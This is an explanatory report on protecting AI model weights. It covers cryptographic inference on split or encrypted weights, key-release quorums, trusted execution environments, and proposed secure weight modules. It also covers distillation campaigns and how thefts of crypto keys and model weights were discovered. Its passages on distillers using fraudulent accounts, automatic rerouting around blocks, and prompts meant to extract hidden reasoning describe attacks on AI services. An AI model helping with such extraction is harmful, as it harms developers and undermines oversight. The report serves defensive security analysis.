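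Since 6 × 7 = (5 + 1)(3 + 4) = 15 + 1×3 + 4×5 + 1×4, each party can now calculate its own piece of the answer. A gets 8 + 1×2 + 4×1 + 4 = 18, and B gets 7 + 1×1 + 4×4 = 24. The pieces add up to 42.

The multiplication used one exchange of messages and one set of the dealer's numbers, which the parties must then throw away. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) explains that if the parties used the same mask for two hidden values, the difference between the revealed numbers would equal the difference between the hidden ones. Reusing a mask is the same kind of mistake as reusing k. Anyone who learns the dealer's numbers can also remove the masks, so the quorum must also trust whoever prepares those numbers.

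Three machines can do most of this work without the dealer. W and the input are each split into three pieces, and each machine gets a different pair of weight pieces and the matching pair of input pieces. Each product of a weight piece and an input piece can then be computed by a machine that holds both, and the machines only need to exchange masked results afterwards. *PUMA* (2023) describes a system of this kind for language models. At every layer, its three machines start with such pieces of the weights and of the previous layer's output, and finish with pieces of the new output, so the model runs without any machine having the full weights. Any two of the machines together could rebuild the weights, as any two officers could rebuild a key in a 2-of-3 quorum.

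Multiplying by weights adds comparatively little overhead with these methods. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes linear operations on shares as efficient, but notes that the very large matrices in a language model increase the overhead. A language model also multiplies intermediate values by one another to calculate how much attention each token should give the others. These multiplications must be hidden even if the weights are public.

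### The steps that do not split

Between multiplications, a network applies functions that the parties cannot apply to their pieces separately. One simple function, used in many networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the hidden number is 3, and A holds 10 and B holds −7, applying the function to each piece gives 10 and 0, which add up to 10 instead of 3. The parties need the sign of the sum, which can depend on every digit of both pieces because carrying from the lowest digits can change the highest. They have to compare the numbers digit by digit, using many small hidden multiplications, some of which must wait for the results of others.

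Language models mostly use smoother functions, which are harder. The softmax step turns scores into proportions using exponentials and a division. Another step rescales a list of numbers using an inverse square root. Even rounding is difficult. Multiplying two numbers that have 12 binary digits after the point gives a result with 24, and the parties cannot drop the extra 12 exactly by each working only on its own piece.

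In ordinary use, multiplying by the weights takes most of the time and the non-linear functions take little. Cryptography reverses this, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), which reviews 62 systems for running language models on hidden data. As a result, most designers have focused more on finding faster approximations of the non-linear functions than on improving the underlying protocols.

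Ma and colleagues found that SIGMA, the best earlier system of its type, spent 56 per cent of its running time on the non-linear steps and rounding when it ran BERT-base, a small text-analysis model with about 110 million weights. Their own software cut this share to 42 per cent. So the non-linear steps still take far longer than you would expect from the arithmetic in them, but in the newest systems they do not always take up most of the running time.

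SIGMA and FuseFSS are fast because they use function secret sharing. The machines reveal a masked version of a number, and each then uses a key prepared in advance to calculate its own piece of the comparison without communicating with the other. This reduces the number of messages but requires a very large supply of single-use keys. For Llama 3.1 8B and an input of 64 tokens, FuseFSS took 10.6 seconds to produce a result, after a dealer had prepared 160 gigabytes of keys.

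### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes most of the messages between machines. A machine can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only someone with the decryption key can read the result. Because these are the only operations available, designers have to replace softmax and the other non-linear functions with long sums of products. Each multiplication also uses up part of an encrypted number's capacity for further multiplication, so the machine must regularly restore that capacity through a slow step called bootstrapping.

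The fastest recent results are for Llama 3 8B. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, processed a 128-token encrypted prompt in 85.3 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) and 21.6 seconds on eight. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, needed 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one GPU of a different type. These timings cover reading the prompt but not writing an answer.

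But in these systems only the prompt is secret. The server holds the weights in readable form, so a thief who broke in would find them there, and Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. To hide them, the developer would have to encrypt them too, and the server would then multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers throughout. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) says this kind of multiplication takes substantially more computation. The published times are therefore best taken as a minimum for a version with hidden weights.

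Someone would have to use a decryption key for every answer from an encrypted model. If that key also decrypted the weights, as it would in the simplest design, the developer would have to split it among a quorum whose machines jointly decrypted only the answers. The quorum would again be guarding a short secret, but it would have to take part in every reply.

### Seconds and gigabytes per token

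Das and colleagues compared four leading systems and estimated what each would need for larger models. Each entry gives the time taken and the data sent to produce one token.

| System | Method | Published, 7 to 13 billion weights | Estimate, 70 billion | Estimate, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | MPC by two machines, with a dealer | 23–38 s; 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s; 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys | 6.4 min; 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
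| *PUMA* (2023) | MPC by three machines | 164 s; 2.1 GB | 27 min; 21 GB | 2.6 h; 119 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Homomorphic encryption and MPC between two machines | 14 min; 5.6 GB | 2.3 h; 18 GB | 13 h; 43 GB |
| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic encryption | 28 min for one prompt; 52 s each for 32 at once | 4 h; 7.6 min | 23 h; 44 min |

An ordinary service takes tens of milliseconds to produce a token from a model with 70 billion weights. Compared with 30 milliseconds, SIGMA's estimated 115 seconds would be almost 4,000 times as long, and BumbleBee's 2.3 hours would be about 280,000 times as long. Das and colleagues put the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

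Sources also give different times for the same system. The *PUMA* figure in the table is for the second token of an answer, while *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about 5 minutes per token. For BumbleBee, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes per token where the table has 14. These differences are small next to a gap of a thousand times or more, but the ranking of the systems is unreliable. Among the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, Das and colleagues found only one they could compare directly, because the others differed in what they protected, what they counted or which model they ran. SIGMA's times, for example, leave out the preparation of its keys. Sending the estimated 1.4 terabytes of keys over a fast office network would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the calculation.

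The estimates for larger models come from extending a curve well beyond the data. The curve predicted SIGMA's time for 13 billion weights to within 8 per cent from three smaller models, but 405 billion weights is 31 times the size of the largest model measured. The largest model that any conventional system in the review had run also had 13 billion weights. That maximum has not changed since 2024, while openly documented models have passed a trillion weights. A newer system, FLUTE, handles 70 billion weights by encrypting only part of the calculation.

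Most of these systems also solve a different problem from putting weights under a quorum's control. Of the 62, 49 protect both the prompt and the weights, usually by hiding the customer's prompt from the provider and the provider's weights from the customer. This stops a customer from copying the model, but the weights remain on the provider's server, where a thief would look for them. Of the four systems in the table, *PUMA* is the clearest model for a quorum over weights, because it divides them among three machines that different people could control.

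Designers also often assume too weak an attacker. In 55 of the 62 systems, they assumed that every machine follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from what it receives. THORChain's attacker did not follow the protocol. Someone who takes over a machine in a quorum might send false values to make the others leak their pieces, and protocols that withstand this have more overhead. Das and colleagues counted only four systems designed for such attackers.

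### The corrected claim and what could overturn it

Machines can run a model on pieces of its weights, but this currently takes too much time and communication for a frontier service. At SIGMA's estimated speed for a model with 70 billion weights, a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours and require the machines to exchange some 29 terabytes, not counting the keys. Frontier models are larger, and many produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Developers who want to protect weights in use therefore turn to trusted execution environments, which keep the weights whole but use hardware to isolate them. *Trusted Model Environment* cites benchmarks in which these environments slow the work by less than 7 per cent.

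Better software could shrink the gap considerably. You et al. ran an existing homomorphic version of BERT-base on one GPU in 24.6 seconds. Its designers had reported 602 seconds on the same model of GPU, so better use of the processor alone made it almost 25 times faster. Closing a gap of a thousand to a hundred thousand times would take between two and four more gains of that size. The easiest savings usually come first, though, and adding processors helps less and less. Eight GPUs ran Llama 3 8B only about four times as fast as one. Past gains are also hard to interpret. Das et al. found real cryptographic progress in 49 of the 62 papers, but smaller models, approximations that need less computation or different ways of counting always contributed to the headline speed-up.

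Faster connections would help MPC more than they would help homomorphic encryption. Sending the 58 gigabytes that SIGMA would need per token would take 77 minutes over a link of 100 megabits per second, but just over a second over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second. Ma and colleagues estimate that FuseFSS would need 3.4 seconds to run BERT-base over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower, long-distance one. So a developer has a strong reason to put the machines side by side. But then they might share a building, an administrator or, like Multichain's servers, a cloud account, which would tend to remove the reason for splitting the model.

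Developers could also make models easier to run on hidden values by using simpler non-linear steps, or fewer of them. Researchers already do this in small experiments, and 54 of the 62 systems approximate or modify the original model in some way. It is unclear how much ability a frontier model would lose. A model trained with such steps from the start might lose less than one altered afterwards, but its developer would have to commit to a design chosen for secrecy before anyone knew how well it would perform.

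Slow use might be acceptable for a few purposes. Separate organisations can already hold pieces of a small model's weights and run it together, if it answers rarely and the owner can wait minutes per token. Hiding the prompt as well would create a problem for a developer that filters requests for abuse. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that efficient private inference could make such monitoring harder, and they suggest controlling who has access and checking the final output instead. If the organisations only need to protect the weights, they could leave prompts and answers readable and hide just the values in between, so the developer's usual filters would still work.

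## What a quorum controls once weights are running

Running a model on pieces of its weights takes far too long for a chat service, so a developer has to give its servers the whole set. A quorum can decide whether a server gets the weights and which software it must be running when it does. After that, the server answers requests without further approval.

### From the disk to the accelerator

A developer encrypts the weight file with a data key, a random 32-byte number, and then encrypts the data key with the key-encryption key. The developer can store the encrypted data key next to the encrypted file, since neither is useful without the key-encryption key. To replace the key-encryption key, the developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the terabytes of weights.

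The quorum holds the key-encryption key, and its members can use it without assembling it. The toy example for signatures also works here, with two parties holding 4 and 9 as pieces of the private key 2, whose public key is 4. To encrypt a data key of 6, the developer picks a random number, say 3, and stores two numbers. The first is 2³, or 8, and the second is 16, the remainder when 6 × 4³ is divided by 23.

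To unlock the data key, the parties need the remainder of 4³, which is 18. Party A raises 8 to the power of its piece, 4, and gets 2. Party B raises 8 to the power of its piece, 9, and gets 9. Multiplying the two results gives 18, and the only data key that gives 16 when multiplied by 18 is 6. Real systems use far larger numbers, and the parties encrypt their results before sending them to the server, so neither party sees the data key.

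The table follows the weights from storage to use. The key service is the program that handles requests for the data key.

| Step | What happens | Does the quorum have a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The encrypted weights and the locked data key sit on a disk | Yes: nobody can read the file without the key-encryption key |
| Start-up | A server starts its software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor signs a hash of that software and a random number the key service has just sent | No |
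| Check | The key service verifies the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved software | Yes, through the list |
| Release | The key holders unlock the data key for that server | Yes, for the last time |
| Loading | The server decrypts the file and copies the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that run the model | No |
| Service | The accelerators read the weights for every token | No |

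The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation. The weights spend most of their time in the last two steps. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes AI services as loading weights when they start, keeping them in accelerator memory throughout and never changing them, so one copy may serve millions of requests. There is less security guidance for this stage. RAND's lifecycle guide lists six controls for weights in deployment, which cover access, storage and transmission, but none deals specifically with weights in use.

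Replacing the key-encryption key doesn't protect weights that are already loaded. A server that has decrypted them no longer needs that key or the data key it encrypts, and neither does anyone who has copied the decrypted weights from the server.

### One approval, weeks of use

Two officers who approve a cryptocurrency transfer usually authorize only that transfer, which the network processes once. If they release a data key instead, they allow a server to answer any number of requests until someone switches it off. Among the custody thefts, Drift's is the closest parallel. Its council members unknowingly approved the transfer of an administrator's role, and the attacker needed no further approval to use it.

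Releases are also too frequent for people to review. Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 servers and each restarts once a week, for an update or after a fault. That makes about 143 releases a day, or one every ten minutes. Two people who each spent five minutes on every request would together need about 24 working hours a day. Nearly all the requests would be legitimate and look alike, so the reviewers would probably soon stop reading them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns of similar fatigue and rubber-stamping when people have to approve AI agents' actions in bulk.

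People approve a release policy rather than each request for the data key. A policy might allow the key to go to any server in two named data centres whose attestation shows one of two approved software versions, up to a limit of 1,000 servers at a time. Machines apply the policy to each request, and people vote only when it changes. That happens perhaps once or twice a week, when a new software version is ready, so two people can spend an hour on each change.

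An attacker then has little reason to target individual key releases. If they can get one malicious software version onto the approved list, every server running it will receive the key, and every release will follow the policy. They could also take over the key service. At Binance, if the first accounts are right, the signing system was supposed to check every withdrawal but signed the thieves' withdrawals.

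A developer can avoid depending on one key service by splitting the key-encryption key among separate machines run by different teams. Each machine checks the attestation and the policy itself before it contributes its piece. An attacker would then have to corrupt two machines, unless they all run under the same cloud account, as Multichain's servers reportedly did, or load the policy from the same file. The quorum also has to control changes to its own membership, or an attacker could start by changing who belongs to it.

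The people who vote on a new version may have the same problem as Bybit's officers. They add a hash to the list, typically a string of 64 characters that nobody can recognise as good or bad, so they need an independent way to connect it with code that someone has reviewed. If the developer sets up its software so that the same source code always produces the same program, two teams can each build it on their own machines and compare their hashes with the one in the request. The reviewers also have to remove old versions from the list. THORChain lost its money through flaws that the original maintainers had already fixed, and a policy that still accepts last year's software could let an attacker exploit fixed flaws in the same way.

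Permissions that expire would give the quorum back some control. If the quorum withdrew a software version and the weekly restarts were spread evenly, half the servers would still be running that version after three and a half days, and the last would stop after a week. If every server had to renew its permission hourly, all of them would stop within an hour. But the key service would then handle 24,000 renewals a day instead of 143 releases, and if it failed for more than an hour, the model would go offline. Expiry also works only if the approved software erases the weights when permission lapses.

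### Trusted execution environments and their limits

On an ordinary server, an administrator could bypass a release policy by reading the weights from memory, or by starting different software once the key arrived, without asking anyone in the quorum. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to shut out administrators and the cloud company's control software.

Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance among the priorities that Gekker and colleagues drew from interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society. They report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring it to production inference. They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. One obstacle is managing keys for large numbers of servers. Another is that security staff investigating an incident can't simply look inside the protected area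 to see what went wrong.

Confidential computing slows inference much less than MPC does. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, while the benchmarks cited earlier were below 7 per cent. The difference may come from the hardware or the workload. An answer that normally takes 15 seconds would take one to three seconds longer, compared with about 16 hours in total at SIGMA's estimated speed. Even so, Jain and colleagues say the delay is why most inference runs without confidential computing.

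Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If an approved version has a flaw that lets an outsider read the weights, its hash still matches the list. Attestation also depends on the processor's maker, because the key service trusts the keys behind the signature, and Gekker and colleagues note that key management in TEE systems defaults to the hardware vendor. An attacker who could forge those signatures could obtain the data key for any machine, even if every human approver did their job properly.

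Gekker and colleagues also say that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights. If there are 30, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14 per cent. One compromise is enough, whereas an attacker facing a quorum has to succeed several times. Large models also run on many machines at once, and according to Jain and colleagues, a single machine or accelerator outside the protected environment breaks the protection.

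Sources disagree about whether weights stay encrypted in accelerator memory. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* reports a claim by Corvex, a cloud company, that its March 2026 product keeps them encrypted there. The product checks the hardware by attestation before it decrypts anything, and it uses Nvidia's confidential computing. Jain and colleagues write that on two recent generations of Nvidia accelerators, this technology controls who can read the memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted because the chips have to read them so fast. They conclude that someone with physical access to the hardware may still be able to recover the weights. Their account is more specific than the product announcement, so it is the safer one to plan around.

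Developers often rent accelerators in other companies' buildings, where a quorum of the developer's employees has no authority over who enters or who repairs the machines.

### A sealed module for weights

Gekker and colleagues also propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them internally. Hardware security modules already do something similar for short keys. They keep a key inside and let other machines request only a few operations, such as signing. But a secure weight module would need what amounts to a whole AI accelerator, rather than the simple circuits that are enough for a hardware security module.

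The proposal removes most of the software a TEE relies on. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only the operations needed for inference. Its memory would have one part for weights, which the owner could write only once, and a separate part for inputs and outputs. The connections between the two would be fixed so that weights could not leak across. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected. The device might also be simple enough for engineers to prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

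Gekker and colleagues want the hardware to enforce these rules, so that no software fault can switch them off. The module should detect intrusion and erase its secrets in response. It should also meet tougher requirements than FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, which was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. The module should slow the model by less than about 10 per cent, and they expect most of any slowdown to come from the accelerator's design rather than the security features.

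Nobody has built such a module for frontier models. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. It ranked eighth in importance among their priorities but was not among the ten most cost-effective.

If a secure weight module kept its weights through a restart, the quorum would have to approve only loading the weights into a new module or updating a module's internal software, and most of the 143 daily releases would become unnecessary. But the quorum could no longer stop a running module by withholding the weights at its next restart, unless the designers required renewed approval. A model too large for one module would need several, and these would have to encrypt the values they pass to one another, because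 anyone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting a whole building instead, which it says developers can do now with proven technology. The facilities would divide their systems into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND designed them for SL5, the security level it considered out of reach in 2024. Because they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Fixed software would help a quorum because the list of approved versions would rarely change and each proposed change would stand out.

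*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that have one model's weights built permanently into the circuits, so there is no weight file to unlock. A quorum could control the manufacture of such chips, but the factory would presumably need the weights in some form. Anyone who took a finished chip could run the model on it unless the chip required authorisation.

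### What a model's answers give away

None of these measures hides the text that the model sends to customers. A thief can collect a million well-made signatures without getting any closer to the signing key, but every answer from a model is an example of what it can do, and other developers can train on those examples. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and adjusts the weights of its own model until it gives similar ones.

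Distillation produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, whereas the attacks that solve for a layer recover original weights. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run.

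A quorum over weights can't prevent this, because every step it controls has gone as intended. The server runs approved software, the key holders released the data key under the policy, and the questions arrive through the developer's paid service. Limits on each customer don't help much either. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI) had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach.

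A secure weight module would have the same weakness. Gekker and colleagues suggest that its designers could watch for suspicious patterns of questions and limit what each answer reveals, for instance by withholding the model's written reasoning or the scores it gives to possible next tokens, or by adding small random changes. But the answers must stay useful to customers, so they also remain useful for training another model. Decades of research have made it possible to prove that a hardware security module's operations are safe, and Gekker and colleagues say that no equivalent research exists for AI inference. They treat distillation as an open problem that designers must address before secure weight modules can do all that their supporters hope.

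### The US advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of systematically extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

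According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They also say some requests tried to make models write out reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models to train two versions of its Kimi model.

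The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, judging that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Moonshot had previously denied that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from distillation, telling Chinese media that they came from changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

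It is hard to judge how much the six companies gained from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two unnamed people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The answer matters for policy in both countries. Distillation is common and legal, as Reuters notes and the agencies partly acknowledge, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

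Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists three steps the agencies recommended that AI companies take immediately: detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another and with cloud providers. The Next Web objects to the second step because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out. A quorum could be useful here, although not for defending the weights. A developer could require two people to approve any rule that decides which customers receive altered answers, as it might for a release policy.

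A weight thief still gains more than a distiller. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect the later refinement of a model, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs that create its basic abilities. A distiller therefore needs a capable model of its own. A thief gets the results of both stages, including abilities the developer has never offered to customers.

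## How soon a theft becomes known

American agencies could quantify distillation because a distiller has to send every question to the developer's own service. Someone who has copied the weights never needs to contact the developer again. By contrast, people tend to assume that a cryptocurrency theft is noticed at once, because every transfer is recorded on a public ledger. To test that assumption, we need to separate three events: a thief copies the secret, the thief uses it, and somebody notices.

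### Copying a secret and using it

Copying a signing key, like copying weights, does not in itself alert the owner, because the original file is unchanged and the owner can go on signing as before. The key may even be easier to copy unnoticed because it is tiny, while someone copying weights has to get past whatever monitoring the developer has on outgoing data.

Some thieves have not needed to access the owner's computers. *The private key of 15 billion dollars in Bitcoin was accidentally cracked* (BUBBLE, 2025) describes wallet software that chose its keys from only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. A computer testing a million keys per second would try them all in about 72 minutes. The attacker compares each candidate with the accounts on the public ledger, so the owner cannot detect the search.

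Unlike stolen model weights, a stolen signing key is useful only for authorising transfers, so a thief who wants the money has to make one, and the ledger permanently records its time, amount and destination. The thief also has a reason to hurry, because the stolen key becomes worthless if the owner moves the money to an account with a different key.

A thief can run stolen model weights on private machines, where only the thief has records of their use. The developer can't affect the stolen copy by changing its own, and the stolen copy loses value only as newer models overtake it. The thief therefore loses something by waiting to use the weights, but very little by keeping the theft secret.

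A ledger entry doesn't show whether a transfer was a theft, so to recognize one, someone has to know what the owner intended. Cryptocurrency owners usually discover a theft because the money is gone. But a developer whose weights have been copied by a thief still has the file, its service runs normally, and its customers have no reason to complain.

### Fifteen minutes at Binance, six days at Ronin

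The Binance theft of October 2026 comes close to the popular picture of a theft that is seen as it happens. On Crypto Valley Journal's timeline, the first money left at 4:05 p.m. New York time (20:05 UTC), and five wallets sent about $296 million to a single address within four minutes. *How Binance's $6.3 billion hack went down across the world* (Yaffe-Bellany, 2026) reports that the transactions began to cause alarm inside the company at about 4:20 p.m. Outside analysts could watch the money leave in real time.

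That is a delay of about 15 minutes, but the main phase of the theft was over by 4:24. The attackers took more from Binance's wallets on two other blockchains at about 7:05, nearly three hours after staff had noticed. Early notice still helped the companies that issue some of the stolen coins to freeze them.

The attackers' preparations were on public ledgers too. At least 36 hours before the theft, a new wallet received three tiny payments through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where money comes from. About four hours before, the attackers published the program that would later drain Binance's Ethereum wallet. These steps apparently alarmed nobody, understandably, since people create wallets and publish programs all the time. At Drift, the accounts that held the attacker's saved approvals had been on the ledger for nine days before the theft. Analysts could identify the relevant entries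 only after they knew about the thefts.

Ronin's owners took much longer to notice. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game *Axie Infinity*. To use ether there, players deposited it in a bridge, a program on Ethereum that held the ether while equivalent tokens circulated on Ronin. Five of Ronin's nine validators, the machines that confirm its transactions, had to sign each withdrawal.

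Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the attacker obtained five signatures. Four came from validators run by Sky Mavis, whose systems the attacker had broken into. The fifth came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. The DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but no one withdrew the permission.

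On 23 March 2022 the attacker removed 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar, in two transactions. Sky Mavis learned of this on 29 March, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. Fortune (2022) gives the same two dates, which supports the reported delay of six days. The ledger independently confirms the date of the theft, but the public has only Sky Mavis's account of when the company discovered it. Sky Mavis had little reason to exaggerate the delay.

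Throughout those six days, anyone could have compared the ether in the bridge with the tokens meant to represent it. A regular automatic comparison of the two totals would have revealed the theft sooner. When the theft was announced, the attacker had not yet moved most of the money on. Sky Mavis afterwards raised the quorum from five signatures to eight, which makes a repeat harder but would not have sped up the discovery.

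### LuBian and the theft that looked like housekeeping

In 2020 LuBian was one of the world's largest mining pools, which are groups of machines that jointly earn new bitcoin. On 2 August 2025 the blockchain analysis company Arkham reported that someone had taken 127,426 bitcoin from LuBian on 28 December 2020 (Arkham, 2025). The coins were worth $3.5 billion when they were taken and made up more than 90 per cent of the pool's holdings. Arkham said it was the first to report the theft, which had happened four years and seven months earlier.

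The general public learned of the theft only in 2025, but LuBian seems to have known within days of the theft, because it moved its remaining coins to new wallets on 31 December. Someone also spent 1.4 bitcoin on 1,516 transactions to the thief's addresses, with messages asking for the money back. BUBBLE points out that anyone able to guess LuBian's weak keys could have sent these messages. Arkham thinks an impostor is unlikely, given how much the sender spent. Whoever sent them, the messages were on the public ledger for years.

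Specialists had also come close to discovering the theft. Before Arkham's report, Milk Sad, a group of researchers who investigate wallets with guessable keys, wrote that one range of weak keys had once held tens of thousands of bitcoin. According to BUBBLE, the group connected the range with LuBian and saw the huge outflow of December 2020, but could not tell whether thieves had taken the coins or LuBian's managers had sold them while the price was high. The pool stopped mining in early 2021, but this did not settle the question because, according to DL News, observers attributed it to pressure from regulators in China and Iran.

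Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) describes more than 227,000 other weak wallets that unknown people emptied, mostly between December 2023 and January 2025. The author suspects theft, but says it is hard to know "until the real owner comes forward and declares it a theft".

What happened at LuBian remained in dispute even after the loss became public. On 14 October 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a claim to about 127,271 bitcoin already in its custody, then worth about $15 billion, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). These were the missing coins. US prosecutors accuse the businessman Chen Zhi of laundering money through LuBian, which he denies. Representatives of both Chen and LuBian say in court filings that a hacker took the coins in 2020.

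The US government has not explained how it got the LuBian coins. In Bloomberg's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs says it remains unclear whether this was "a hack, an internal theft, or a government operation". A Chinese cybersecurity agency blames the United States, partly because the coins moved so quietly and so late, which it considers more typical of a government than of criminals, according to Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025). That is weak evidence about LuBian, since a criminal might also wait for attention to fade, but a government that had stolen model weights would probably behave this way.

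| Theft | First transfer on the ledger | Owner noticed | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | 29 October 2026, 20:05 UTC | About 15 minutes later | The same day |
| Ronin | 23 March 2022 | 29 March 2022 | 29 March 2022 |
| LuBian | 28 December 2020 | Apparently by 31 December 2020 | 2 August 2025 |

The ledger recorded all three thefts promptly, but how soon anyone noticed depended on who was watching, and the public found out sooner if the owner disclosed the theft.

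### How the known weight leaks came to light

The best-known cases of weights getting out became public because somebody published the files.

- In October 2022 intruders took source code and model files from NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and AI-generated images. The files soon appeared as a public download, and the company confirmed that someone had broken into its code repositories.
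- In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process.
- In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where people noticed that it answered much like the models of the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model.

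Alarms on Meta's and Mistral's own servers could not have caught the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, because both companies had deliberately given the files to the people or organisations from which they leaked. A quorum would probably have approved sharing the files in both cases.

These cases provide almost no evidence about thieves who keep the weights for themselves. Uploading a model to a public website reveals the theft, so a spy would avoid doing it. Three known leaks by people who made the weights public are therefore compatible with spies having stolen no models or several.

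A thief who kept the theft secret might still reveal it by selling access to the model, but the stolen model would be hard to recognise. Distillation can also make one company's model answer like another's, so a resemblance to Claude or GPT would not prove that anyone had stolen weights. Otherwise, evidence of the theft would have to come from the developer's logs, an informant, or an intelligence agency that found the file on someone else's network.

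A theft of other secrets from an AI company suggests how long a theft of weights could go unnoticed. According to a US indictment, the Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted the material into a notes program and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google found the uploads around the end of 2023, about 19 months after the first one, when it searched his network records after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Text documents are far smaller than weights, so a theft of weights may not go unnoticed for as long, but the case shows that a large developer with its own security staff can miss repeated copying by an employee.

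Companies do not always disclose the break-ins they notice. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff that an intruder had got into an internal discussion forum and taken details of its technology. The intruder had not reached the systems that hold OpenAI's models. The public learned of the break-in from the press in July 2024.

### What members of Congress asked

On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for a description of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters report on the letters, says that few cases of weight theft are known, though OpenAI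 and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger humanity.

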